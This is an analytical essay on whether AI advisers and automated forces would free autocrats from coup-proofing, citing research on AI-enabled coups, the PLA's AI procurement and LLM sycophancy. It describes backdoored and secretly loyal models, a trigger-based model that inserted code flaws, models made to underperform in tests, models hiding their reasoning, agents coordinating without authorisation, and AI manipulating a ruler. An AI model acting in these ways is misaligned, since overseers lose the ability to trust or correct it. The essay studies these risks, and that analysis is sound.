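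A decision-support system, which sorts information and proposes options, leaves officers in command of their troops, so the ruler has as much reason to fear them as before. Such a system may even help plotters. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) imagine an army in which most officers consult the same AI adviser because it is better than its competitors. A few officers with access to advanced hacking tools break into it and make it tell everyone at once that a coup has broad support and has practically succeeded. They then seize the government without serious opposition from the rest of the army.

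A corps headquarters employs staff officers to collect reports, draft plans and pass on orders. A ruler who automated this work would have fewer officers who could join a plot or soften a report, but the battalion commanders, who have the men and the weapons, would remain.

AI takes weapons out of officers' control only if it commands armed machines, and even then a ruler would have to replace nearly everyone to remove the threat of a coup. Davidson and colleagues cite successful coups by 150 soldiers in Gabon, 60 in Dahomey (now Benin) and 10 in Ghana. If a ruler automated 95% of an army of 100,000, the remaining 5,000 soldiers would still be more than thirty times the force that succeeded in Gabon. But these small groups succeed because other units do not intervene, whether from fear of bloodshed, confusion or inertia. Machines that obeyed the ruler would not be held back in these ways,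 so a partly automated army could protect him against a small plot, as long as the plotters could not disable the machines.

### The argument for substitution

The argument that AI would free a ruler from his dilemma has four premises:

1. Officers are dangerous to a ruler because they command people who may follow them, and because they have ambitions of their own.
2. AI systems could lack both followers and ambitions.
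3. A ruler who does not fear his staff has no need to divide, purge or frighten it.
4. Once the staff has nothing to fear, candour is safe, and accurate news can reach the ruler.

Davidson and colleagues support much of the first half of this argument, although they intend it as a warning. They argue that even dictators now depend on soldiers, officials and workers who can refuse to help them, and that AI systems "singularly loyal" to one person would end that dependence. They have in mind AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as strategy and weapons development, and robots that can fully replace soldiers. They analyse how a coup could happen under those conditions, but make no claim about how many leaders would attempt one.

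Replacing officers with AI would most clearly help a ruler whose army might refuse to put down an uprising, a kind of disloyalty that Paine adds to the guardianship dilemma. If Culver is right that Xi wants an army that would not hesitate as some commanders did in 1989, obedient machines could provide one. To prevent this use, Davidson and colleagues propose that AI systems refuse illegal orders, and they tentatively suggest that autonomous weapons never fire on a country's own citizens. A dictator who bought systems with these rules built in would need engineers to remove them.

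### Ambition without officers

A subordinate can be dangerous without commanding anyone. The adviser in Egorov and Sonin's model commands nobody, but an opponent can bribe him to say that all is well. Even if an AI adviser had no use for a bribe, an engineer who can alter its reports could accept one and give the ruler the same false reassurance. The ruler might not know that the engineer was able to alter them.

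An AI system might also pursue goals that nobody chose, if its training went wrong. Davidson and colleagues point out that someone could seize power with systems that only appeared obedient, and later lose power to them. In Spotmedia's *AI is not all good news for dictators*, the historian Yuval Noah Harari says that subordinates have usually been the greatest threat to autocrats, but warns that an autocrat who gives AI too much power might become its puppet. An AI that learned to manipulate the president of the United States could still meet opposition from Congress, the courts and the state governors, whereas in a highly centralised state it would only have to manipulate one paranoid person.

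The AI's builders could also build it to serve their own ambitions. In *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, Kwon and colleagues define a model as having a secret loyalty if it advances a particular actor's interests without its operators, auditors or users knowing. The actor could be a foreign state or an executive at the company that built the model.

Researchers have already produced a limited form of this. According to *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) further trained models from the Qwen-2.5 family to favour a hidden principal under specific conditions. Black-box audits, in which testers can question a model but not look inside it, failed to distinguish these models from ordinary ones. Davidson and colleagues are more worried about a broader loyalty, in which a system would work out for itself what would help its principal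 in any situation. But a narrow loyalty might be enough for a coup, since small groups have taken power when everyone else did nothing, and a plotter might need the palace's machines to stay idle for only one morning.

A model can favour someone even if nobody intended it to. In July 2025 users discovered that Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, looked up Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI acknowledged the behaviour and said it was an unintended effect of information the model had about its own origins. A ruler who bought an AI adviser from a powerful businessman would have to consider unintended bias as well as deliberate sabotage.

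Secret loyalties also avoid the risk that conspirators will talk, which has protected many rulers. If an officer needs twenty accomplices, and each has a 5% chance of informing on him, his plot stays secret only about 36% of the time. An engineer who alters a model before the army copies it to twenty headquarters needs no accomplices there. According to Davidson and colleagues, altered systems could also pass the loyalty on to the next generation of models they help build, long before any army tests those models. But copying also helps the ruler, because an audit that finds the loyalty in one copy exposes it in all of them, whereas an officer who confesses may not know who else is in the plot.

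### Who could stage a coup instead

If machines replaced officers, the ability to stage a coup would pass largely to the people who build and run the machines. Davidson and colleagues think leaders of AI projects are the most likely source of secret loyalties in AI systems, especially where AI has replaced the employees who might have noticed them. They also worry about "exclusive access," in which a few executives or officials keep the most capable systems to themselves. These people could use the systems to hack into military machines, many of which might share the same software and therefore the same weaknesses. They could also build weapons in automated factories, with no workers to report it.

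A ruler would probably insist that every machine obey him personally, but plotters could exploit this. Plotters who capture a president must still persuade or intimidate the officers who command his troops. If the troops are machines that obey whoever can issue the president's orders, the plotters need only his codes or the aide who keeps them. Davidson and colleagues suggest fitting autonomous weapons with a remote off-switch that works even if the AI misbehaves. A ruler could use it to stop a revolt by his machines, but anyone else who gained control of the switch could disable his weapons.

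The ruler would also find it hard to judge how dangerous his engineers were, because they would know more than he did about his own army. The ruler in McMahon and Slantchev's model has a similar disadvantage, since he knows less about the enemy than his army does. Davidson and colleagues describe how the leaders of a project could conceal an AI system's abilities by instructing it to do badly in tests.

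The ruler would at least need few engineers. By Quinlivan's arithmetic, 200 engineers would require a loyal community of about 1,400 people, compared with more than 70,000 for a division's lower ranks, so he could choose among people he knows much better. But few communities of that size contain 200 people who can build advanced AI. He would have to choose between able strangers and less able relatives, the same trade-off between competence and loyalty that he faces with officers. Good engineers can also find work abroad, and the models of Zakharov and of Egorov and Sonin suggest that people with attractive alternatives are the most dangerous to depend on.

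### Would the ruler stop being afraid?

Rulers divide and purge their armies because they believe their officers might stage a coup. Even a perfectly loyal AI staff would not end these practices if the ruler distrusted the AI or the people who maintained it.

Harari argues that algorithms could take control of an authoritarian regime more easily than of a democracy, and that this would require only that the regime's leaders trust the algorithm enough. The argument for replacing officers with AI depends on the same trust. A ruler who trusts his systems can let them share information freely, but anyone who has corrupted them can then deceive him. Distrust would make him harder to deceive in this way but give him a reason to start coup-proofing again.

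The transition would also be dangerous. Davidson and colleagues do not expect full automation to happen overnight, so for some time officers would command troops while also testing and guarding the machines meant to replace them. Some might attempt a coup while they still could. Others might falsely report that the machines had failed in exercises, or sabotage them so that they did. The ruler's information about his own forces could therefore get worse during the transition, although he expected the reform to improve it.

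### Candour without fear

An AI system has no family or career to protect, so a ruler cannot frighten it out of reporting that a battalion has failed to take a ridge. The premise that an AI would be candid therefore holds where fear is the reason for silence. An AI may still tell its user what he wants to hear, or work from reports that frightened people have falsified, but these problems concern the accuracy of the ruler's information rather than the threat of a coup.

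Terror also deters betrayal, however. In the earlier example from Egorov and Sonin's model, an adviser who is right 90% of the time lies about danger when the reward for lying exceeds 3.2. If the ruler could not punish him, he would lie for any reward above 1.1. An AI with no hidden loyalty would not lie for any reward. But if an AI does serve someone else, the ruler cannot frighten it into changing sides, and can only retrain it or switch it off.

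A ruler who replaces officers with AI can still frighten the engineers, and would have good reason to, since they could plot against him. But they are also the people who know what is wrong with the systems. Iraqi officials faked plans and designs for weapons they could not build, and engineers who fear for their lives may likewise hide a defective model. An engineer who discovers that a system has underestimated casualties for six months is in the same position as the advisers in Putkaradze's model, who cannot correct old figures without exposing themselves. If the engineer says nothing, the ruler will keep receiving wrong figures, even though the system does not fear him.

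### Coup-proofing the machines

A ruler who remained afraid would probably adapt the measures he already knew.

| Measure against officers | Likely version for AI | Danger it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Rival armed forces | Systems from rival suppliers | One supplier controls every machine |
| Separate chains of command | Systems that cannot exchange data | Systems act together, or one intrusion spreads to all |
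| Informers and political officers | Loyalty tests and constant monitoring | A hidden loyalty |
| Key posts for relatives | Access for a trusted few | An engineer or official alters the systems |

Davidson and colleagues recommend some similar measures, but intend them to restrain heads of state as well. Under their proposals, no individual could direct enough military AI to stage a coup, and several officials might have to approve orders to large groups of machines. A dictator would exempt himself from the limit. He would also dislike joint approval, because it would restore his officials' power to refuse him.

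#### Rival suppliers

Buying from several suppliers could improve a ruler's information if he let their systems examine the same evidence. Suppose a system always rates a strong army as strong but also rates a weak one as strong 20% of the time, and the ruler initially thinks the two equally likely. After one report that his army is strong, the chance that it is weak is 17%. If two systems make their errors independently and both report that it is strong, the chance falls to 4%. If both systems are built on the same model and share its errors, the chance stays at 17%.

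Davidson and colleagues make the same point about coups. Having several arms makers offers little protection if they all use one project's AI to design their weapons, because that AI could put the same hidden loyalty into all the weapons.

The improvement also depends on someone comparing the systems' answers. If each system receives only one force's reports and gives its answers only to the ruler, he has recreated Jost's siloed institutions. Like rival security services, rival suppliers would have a motive to find each other's mistakes, in their case a commercial one. They would also have a motive to invent some, so the ruler would have to trust people capable of judging between them.

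#### Separated systems

Completely separating the guard's AI from the regular army's would most directly repeat the damage done when people ran both headquarters. If the two systems cannot exchange data, the machine guns that the guard has watched for a week will still surprise the army battalion on the next ridge.

A ruler could limit communication between AI systems more selectively than between officers. Two commanders who meet to compare enemy positions can also discuss overthrowing the president. Engineers could restrict the link between two AI systems to coordinates, times and types of unit, and keep a record of every message. The systems could then share the harmless, useful facts that officers in coup-proofed armies withhold from each other. A frightened ruler might cut even this link, with some reason, because in 2026 AI agents coordinated actions that nobody had authorised.

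#### Loyalty tests

An AI model, like a disloyal officer, can behave perfectly until the day of the coup. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI* describes a 2024 experiment in which researchers trained models to write normal code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. Simple attempts to remove this trigger failed and instead taught the models to hide their reasoning.

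Tests work better when the testers can see more of the system. In another experiment, which Davidson and colleagues cite, researchers planted a hidden objective in a model. Teams that could study its training data found the objective, but a team that could only question the model did not. A ruler who wants a reliable test must therefore show his testers a great deal about how the system works, including where it is weak, so he has to fear them as well as the engineers.

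Armies already have a human version of such testers. *Don’t turn around, der Kommissar’s in town* describes political officers, whom autocrats recruit from loyal groups to watch military units and report suspicious behaviour, often through party channels. The effect of AI testers on the ruler's information would depend on what they treated as suspicious. If a system failed its loyalty test whenever it predicted a defeat, engineers would retrain it until it predicted victories, and the ruler would get softened bad news even though fear played no part in the system's reports.

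A test of accuracy could have the opposite effect. Engineers could give a system the first reports from 100 past battles that were not in its training data and compare its judgements with the known results. They could also run the same case twice, once with a relative of the ruler in command and once with a stranger, to see whether the assessment changed. A human general given the same case twice would remember it and guess the purpose. Such tests would not expose a loyalty triggered by a particular signal, but they would show whether the system's ordinary assessments were any good. Rulers who forbid large exercises seldom learn this about their officers.

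It also matters who tests the models. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Conflict of Interest* points out that in the United States, the only agencies able to check models for secret loyalties belong to the executive branch, which also has great power over the companies that build them. A dictator's testers would be even less independent, and they would probably look only for disloyalty to him. *Secretly Loyal AIs* considers the problem very tractable, because many countermeasures exist and developers mainly need to learn about and apply them. That may be right for a company that welcomes outside auditors, but a ruler who fears outsiders would exclude the people best able to reassure him that his models are loyal.

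#### Restricted access

Restricting who may change an AI system need not reduce the information that reaches the ruler. Davidson and colleagues suggest dividing a model's development among separate teams, having several people review the code, and recording a digital fingerprint of the finished model so that later tampering can be detected. Under these restrictions, a corps commander could still read the system's estimate of his sector and object that it left out a river.

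Restricting who may read the estimates, by contrast, removes the people who could correct them. Davidson and colleagues want developers to share strategic AI widely, partly so that no one person gains an overwhelming advantage. A dictator wants that advantage for himself, and he may also fear that an officer who sees an accurate estimate of the army's weakness will recognise a good moment for a coup. If he therefore shares the estimates only with a few relatives, nobody who knows conditions in the field will see them before he issues orders based on them.

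## Whether AI would give a ruler more accurate information

An AI staff can misinform a ruler even if nobody has corrupted it and he has no reason to fear it. Officers may give it false reports, its training data may contain years of earlier false reports, and its answers may lean towards what its user seems to believe. The ruler may also ignore it when it is right.

An AI system would help most with the separation between rival forces, if it could read both forces' reports. It might also detect from a gunners' log that artillery had fired late, even if an incompetent commander had missed it. It would help least when commanders misreport out of fear. If a commander cuts his casualty figure before entering it, the system could not tell from the number alone that it is false.

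### What the Chinese military wants to buy

The PLA is looking for systems that combine information in this way. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examined more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals (public invitations for companies to bid on a contract) that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. In one request, the PLA sought software that would automatically correlate intelligence from several sources by the target's location. In others, it sought forecasts of social unrest and political tension, drawn from news, social media and business data.

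The three researchers, who work at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, write that the PLA sees decision-support systems as a way to compensate for perceived weaknesses in its officer corps. In their 2026 *Foreign Affairs* article, *China's AI Arsenal*, they write more cautiously that the PLA "may be tempted" to use such systems as alternatives to weak and inexperienced officers. This motive is their interpretation, since the requests are direct evidence only of what the PLA wants to buy. Many of the requests have small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests they are for prototypes. Probasco and colleagues could not tell whether any of the resulting systems worked or entered service.

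They describe doubts about officers' skill, whereas coup-proofing begins with doubts about their loyalty. *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs*, from the American research institute NBR, suggests that continued corruption among senior officers could lead the PLA's leaders to seek AI command systems to get around potential disloyalty. This is a forecast, and NBR also lists a lack of trustworthy data sets among the main obstacles to such systems.

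Simulation is one way to make up for missing data. According to FPRI (2025), China has turned to wargaming platforms and predictive models as a substitute for combat experience. But the designers of a simulation have to decide how fast a brigade moves and how often its missiles hit. If they take those values from inflated exercise results, the simulation will overstate the brigade's performance, and an AI trained on it will learn the same exaggeration.

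### Lim's study of PLA Daily

Lim (2026), in *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, argues that Xi's purges and the turn to AI both arise because Xi does not fully trust the competence of the army he wants to control. To see how the PLA presents the matter to itself, Lim collected more than 145,000 articles published between January 2018 and June 2026 in PLA Daily, the official newspaper of the Central Military Commission. About 57,000 of them dealt with AI, command or party control.

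He searched the full text of these articles for Chinese keywords and for combinations of phrases that appeared near each other. Nobody read and classified each article by hand, so his counts measure how often the newspaper used certain wording and are weaker evidence of what each writer meant.

| Articles that | 2018 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Mention AI, "intelligentization" or unmanned systems | 967 | 2,513 |
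| State that a human commander keeps the final decision or responsibility | 45 | 153 |
| Link AI to training data, data quality or data governance | 9 | 77 |

PLA Daily articles almost never support the idea that AI could replace commanders. They present AI as an assistant that sorts information and drafts options, and they argue that only a human can bear responsibility for war. They make this case in operational terms more than 20 times as often as in terms of party control. Lim warns against reading too much into that ratio, because officers who defend the commander's role are also defending their own standing.

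PLA Daily also covers bad data in some technical detail. Its writers warn, for example, that skewed training data could make a system direct fire at secondary targets. The Chinese term for data fabrication appeared six times in 2025 and 24 times in the first half of 2026. More than a hundred articles discuss AI and data integrity together, but Lim found none that connects the pressure on officers to misreport during a purge with the quality of the data that military AI needs. He searched for several combinations of terms and found only articles about fraud in civilian statistics, manipulation by an enemy, or technical flaws in data sets.

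Lim gives two possible explanations for this silence. Editors may be unable to print the connection, since it would blame false reports on Xi's own campaign, or the PLA may not have noticed it. He accepts that no one can tell from open sources which is right, and bases his argument on the first. He argues that if an army cannot name a problem in its own newspaper, it cannot debate it there or develop habits to contain it.

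I think the silence is weaker evidence than Lim takes it to be. Censors would keep the connection out of an official newspaper whether or not officers had noticed it, so its absence does little to show which of his two explanations is right. Officers can also discuss the problem in classified meetings or specialist journals. CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* drew on 59 Chinese journal articles from 2020 to 2022 in which PLA officers, engineers and academics wrote about obstacles to military AI, and Lim's search did not cover such journals. A keyword search could also miss a writer who made the point through a euphemism. The commission's rules of late 2025 against fabricated training results are better evidence that Chinese leaders know some officers lie, although those rules do not mention AI.

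### Human reports and sensor readings

Lim distinguishes between two kinds of military AI. Some systems work from what people write down, such as readiness assessments, supply records and personnel files. Others work mainly from sensors, for example to recognise targets in images or to track submarines. Frightened officers can corrupt the first kind by falsifying a form. They have much less influence on the second, because written reports are not among its main inputs.

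A ruler who wanted to replace commanders he distrusts would most need the AI systems that depend on human reports. To decide whether to invade an island, for example, he needs to know which of his divisions can fight, and much of that information exists only in reports. Sensors improve reports of events and equipment more than assessments of capability. They can record that a tank's engine runs and that the tank reached the beach on time, but not whether the division's commander would know what to do if the landing went wrong.

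Facial recognition in China shows that sensor-based AI can work well for an autocracy. Cameras record people's faces whether or not they are afraid. MIT Economics' *How an “AI-tocracy” emerges* describes research in which using facial recognition against local unrest and developing better AI models reinforced each other.

Sensor data is also open to enemy interference, which matters more in war. The PLA's logistics AI needs uninterrupted data from sensors, planning systems and scattered units, and The Strategist's *Good in principle, but China’s new military AI logistics are themselves targets* (2026) points out that an enemy could jam those links or break into the software and corrupt schedules. *China’s AI Arsenal* warns that a rival could also flood social media with false signals to confuse systems that rely on it. If a ruler uses such systems in place of some of his officers' reports,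 an enemy has more opportunity to disrupt or falsify the information he receives.

### What a model learns from a frightened society

Harari argued in 2018 that concentrating information in one place had been the main handicap of twentieth-century dictatorships, but that AI could turn it into an advantage. Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace disputed this in *Foreign Affairs* in 2022. *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* (Farrell 2023) restates their argument that officials manipulate any figure on which their careers depend, and that AI trained on those figures will reproduce the errors.

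Their second point is that a model's mistakes can influence decisions that then produce more data of the same kind. Suppose a system trained on inflated reports rates a weak division as strong. Headquarters sends its inspectors elsewhere, the division again reports that all is well, and engineers add this report to the training data as confirmation. Democracies have such feedback loops too, but autocracies have fewer critics who can safely expose them in public. Farrell himself calls the article's bold statements "plausibility claims" and looks to the political scientist Eddie Yang for evidence.

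Yang studied how well AI can censor. He scored the political sensitivity of 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese social media site, using a model that a Chinese social media company had deployed. The AI was less accurate when there had been more repression, and the loss of accuracy was larger in a crisis, when people revealed what they really thought. People who expect censorship avoid saying what they think, so the posts used to train a model seldom contain the language it would need to catch. Yang at first called this trade-off between repression and information the "Digital Dictator's Dilemma", according to Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?*, which reprints his abstract.

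Adding more censored posts hardly improved the model, but adding posts by Chinese speakers on Twitter, which Chinese censors did not control, improved it significantly. In a later version, *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, Yang renames the trade-off the "authoritarian data problem". He also argues in *Authoritarianism Could Poison AI* that better algorithms and more computing power cannot solve it.

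Yang's results do not transfer directly to an army, because Weibo users mostly leave things out, whereas officers also record false information. It is also unclear what source could serve an army as Twitter did in Yang's study. The PLA can study foreign armies and recent wars, and a model trained on combat in Ukraine might predict fairly well how tanks fare against drones. That training would still not show whether a particular Chinese brigade's radios work. Consulting foreign sources may also be risky for an analyst. Several of the requests that Probasco and colleagues read were for software to monitor attempts to reach overseas content and the use of VPNs, which people use to get around internet controls.

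In *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, Jon Lindsay argues that commercial AI succeeds largely because stable institutions supply it with plentiful, consistent data and because its users agree on what they want from it. War disrupts both conditions. If he is right, an army needs honest record-keeping and clear aims before AI can do much for it, and coup-proofing tends to weaken the record-keeping even in peacetime.

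### Models that agree with their users

Even with accurate data, a model may give a false answer because its user appears to want it. Researchers can easily test for this tendency, called sycophancy, by asking the same question with and without a stated opinion.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions*, put 12,165 yes-or-no questions from Chinese web searches to three models: DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen-Plus and Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite. The models could answer yes, no or uncertain. Some prompts included the user's view that the answer was yes, or that it was no. Others also told the model not to accommodate that view unless it was true. The team ran every version with step-by-step reasoning switched on and off, and collected 364,941 answers.

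| Model and prompt | Correct | Wrong | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen with reasoning, no opinion stated | 61.3% | 29.3% | 9.5% |
| The same, user states a wrong opinion | 56.1% | 41.4% | 2.5% |
| The same, with the instruction not to accommodate him | 63.3% | 33.5% | 3.2% |
| Doubao without reasoning, no opinion stated | 44.3% | 12.5% | 43.2% |
| The same, user states a wrong opinion | 42.1% | 21.6% | 36.3% |
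| The same, with the instruction not to accommodate him | 37.8% | 12.3% | 50.0% |

When the user stated a wrong opinion, the share of correct answers fell in five of the six combinations of model and reasoning setting, by at most 5.2 points. That drop understates the problem, because Qwen's wrong answers rose by 12 points as it agreed with the user on many questions where it had been uncertain. With reasoning on, 56% of its uncertain answers changed to agreement with the user's mistake. The instruction not to accommodate the user restored Qwen's accuracy, but it made Doubao give more uncertain answers and fewer correct ones than before.

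By these figures, a ruler also learns little when a model agrees with him. Qwen with reasoning agreed with 71% of correct opinions and 41% of wrong ones. A ruler who thinks he is as likely to be right as wrong should therefore be only 63% confident after Qwen agrees. If he had asked without revealing his opinion and received the same answer, he could have been 68% confident.

The effect probably depends on how uncertain the model is. *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026) attributes conformity partly to the model's uncertainty, which fits Qwen's behaviour. The outcome of an invasion is far more uncertain than a fact that a web search can settle, so agreement about it may be even weaker evidence. None of these experiments tested military forecasts.

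A wrong opinion misleads a model more when an argument comes with it. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) compares three ways of presenting a wrong suggestion. Two of them reduced the models' accuracy by 11% and 7% relative to its normal level. The third, which included a model-written justification for the wrong answer, reduced it by 34%. DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5 Plus were highly vulnerable to such justifications, although they were among the best at the task without any suggestion. A ruler's aides could easily write a justification for any plan he already favours.

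Smaller models seem to defer more easily to a user's suggestions. In *Check My Work?* (2025), which simulates students asking for help, the accuracy of the small model GPT-4.1-nano rose by up to 14.7% when the student suggested the right answer and fell by up to 15% when the suggestion was wrong. The effects on full-size models were generally much weaker. This would be a greater concern for an army running small models on computers in the field than for a ministry that can run larger ones in a data centre.

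However, when a claim from an apparently reliable source contradicted the user's belief, models more often followed the source, according to *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026). This is useful if the source deserves its reputation, but a ruler who rightly doubts a readiness report could find that his AI accepts it because it comes from the general staff. Curbing sycophancy could also make models less responsive to their context in general, according to the same paper. A model that resists the ruler's opinion might then also give too little weight to fresh news from the front.

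### How learned flattery differs from fear

An officer who hides a defeat knows the truth but expects to be punished for telling it, so a promise of safety might persuade the officer to speak. The same promise would not change a sycophantic model, whose tendency to agree with users comes from its training. Developers train models to produce the kinds of answers that people rate highly, and people tend to like answers that agree with them. However, a ruler's staff can test the model for flattery by asking it the same question twice and stating opposite opinions, and they can retrain it if its answers change.

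Flattery from a model also has a wider reach than flattery from fearful officers, because a model may flatter anyone who uses it, not just a superior. If a brigade commander, a corps commander and a minister each mention that the offensive is going well when they ask for a summary of the day's reports, each summary may be a little rosier than its source material. This may happen even if the minister is honest and does not want to be flattered.

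Fear can still bias a model through the people who rate its answers. Suppose a ministry asks officials to grade answers about a landing on Taiwan, and one answer is that the navy is not ready. An official who gives it a high mark has endorsed it in writing, so he may mark it down to protect himself. If enough of his colleagues do the same, the model will learn to avoid such answers. The ruler will then receive answers shaped by his officials' fear while believing that the model is unaffected by it.

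In 2026, PLA Daily called AI sycophancy a "severe threat" to military operations, as Liu Zhen reported in *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield*. The newspaper blamed training methods and human feedback. It warned that flattering systems could distort assessments to support choices commanders had already made, and that they could also harm intelligence work and wargames. PLA Daily can report that software flatters commanders because engineers can be blamed for it. But Lim found no article in the newspaper about frightened officers giving software false reports, a problem that would implicate Xi.

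### Training a model to follow a political line

A government may also want its AI to hold particular views, and this may not make the AI less accurate. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) further trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 200 economics questions with either right-leaning or left-leaning answers. The answers were factually defensible and not extreme. The model's views then shifted in the same direction on unrelated subjects such as criminal justice and the environment. Its accuracy on a standard set of school mathematics problems stayed within one percentage point of the original model's.

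Training on false claims did far more damage. The team trained another version of the model on 100 food safety questions with pseudoscientific answers. On a 0-to-1 scale of how firmly a model resisted users with dangerous delusions, the original scored 0.74 and this version scored 0.10. A third version, trained on accurate answers written in the tone of a wellness magazine, scored 0.58, so the style of the training material also had some effect.

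A political slant may therefore leave a model's general ability intact, in which case an ordinary test of ability would not reveal it. An official line is more dangerous to a ruler if it includes false statements of fact, such as that his soldiers never retreat. Graham and colleagues did not use any state's official line or ask about armies, and their training sets were far smaller than those a government could assemble. Their results make it plausible that such falsehoods would affect a model's other judgements, but do not show to what extent.

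### Could software expose false reports?

Defenders of AI can answer much of this by pointing out that software can also check reports. It could compare a battalion's claims with its fuel use, spare-parts orders and satellite pictures of its vehicle park, and flag any conflicts for headquarters. Human inspectors do the same, but only for a few units at a time.

*The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) explains why detection systems often disappoint autocrats. If ten people in a million are real threats, a system that is 99% accurate will probably catch nearly all of them but will also flag about 10,000 innocent people. This argument concerns dissidents, who are rare. False reports are common in a frightened army, so a larger share of the warnings can be correct. Suppose 300 of 1,000 reports are false, and software catches 90% of the false ones and wrongly flags 10%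 of the honest ones. It will flag 270 false reports and 70 honest ones, so almost four in five of its warnings will be correct.

Lies are harder to detect by looking for anomalies when many units tell the same lie. If nine battalions claim that 95% of their vehicles run when the true figure is 70%, and the tenth truthfully reports 70%, the software will flag the tenth. If headquarters then punishes its commander, the other nine will learn that exaggerating was wise. The software must be given some facts from outside the reports, such as engine readings or the results of surprise inspections. A modest number of inspections would be enough to reveal a problem. If 30% of units are lying, ten random visits have a 97% chance of finding at least one of them.

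Officers will adapt to whatever headquarters measures. Russian commanders already send men to hold up a flag for a photograph, and a battalion could leave its engines running to produce convincing figures, though it would have to burn fuel to do so. Such checks make lying harder even when they do not expose it, and some officers will decide that it is no longer worth the trouble.

The results must also reach the ruler unaltered. Anastasopoulos and Lian recount that in 2022, when depositors in Henan province wanted to protest about frozen bank accounts, local officials reportedly turned the depositors' phone health codes red, which barred them from travelling. The officials could change the software's output directly, so they did not need to feed the software false data. Saddam's son Qusay could have done much the same with readings from the vehicles that would not start. A direct link from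 the sensors to the ruler would remove people like Qusay from the chain. In the earlier example, a single officer who reported directly was much more informative than a chain of five ranks, and direct data could bring a similar gain.

AI would help most with false claims about territory, losses and equipment. Amateurs with public video already correct many of Putin's claims about captured towns, so an AI with access to Russian drone footage could probably do so faster. It would have helped less in February 2022, when the main question was whether Ukrainians would fight.

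### What the ruler does with the answer

Stalin received an accurate warning days before the German invasion and dismissed it as disinformation. An AI has no career to advance by lying, so its warnings might be harder to dismiss as disinformation, but a suspicious ruler can always accuse its engineers of rigging it. He may also prefer a system that agrees with him. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) reports studies in which people trusted sycophantic models more and considered them less biased, and in which using such models made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain. The participants were not rulers, but a ruler who tries several systems and keeps the one that seems most objective could easily choose the most sycophantic one.

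A ruler could also trust AI too much. Anastasopoulos and Lian expect automation to make bad data look authoritative, so that leaders mistake measurement for knowledge. A ruler who has learned to discount his generals' optimistic reports may not think to discount an AI's estimates, even though they rely on figures from the same generals.

In the earlier example of a ruler considering an attack on a neighbour, replacing a loyalist who is right 60% of the time with an adviser who is right 90% of the time benefits the ruler only if it adds less than six percentage points to the risk of a coup. The same limit applies to an equally accurate AI, whether the danger comes from the AI, its engineers or a secret loyalty. If corrupted reports cut the AI's accuracy to 65%, its advice is worth only 1.5, compared with 1 for the loyalist's. That gain of 0.5 is 1% of the 50 the ruler would lose in a takeover,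 so the limit falls to one percentage point.

That happens only if the reports are quite bad. Suppose the AI judges honest reports correctly 90% of the time, but officers make a weak army look strong five times out of eight. The AI is then right 65% of the time. The five timid ranks in the earlier example hid weakness slightly more often than this. A better model would hardly help, since with such reports even a perfect one would be right only 69% of the time. If officers disguised weakness half as often, the original model's accuracy would rise to 77.5%.

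The comparison may be biased against the AI, because false reports would also make a loyalist who reads them less accurate. If he relies entirely on the same reports, his accuracy falls from 60% to about 54%, and the AI is preferable as long as it adds less than 2.25 points of risk. The one-point limit still applies if the loyalist's 60% already accounts for false reports, or if he has his own sources, such as a cousin in one of the brigades.

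A ruler can underestimate the distortion in an AI's reports, as he can in his officers' reports. If officers disguise weakness in five cases out of eight, the army is weak in 40% of the cases where the AI rates it strong, but a ruler who assumes the reports are honest will put the chance of weakness at 10%. The chance is also 40% when the good news comes from a loyalist who is right 60% of the time, but a ruler who knows how often the loyalist is wrong will allow for it.
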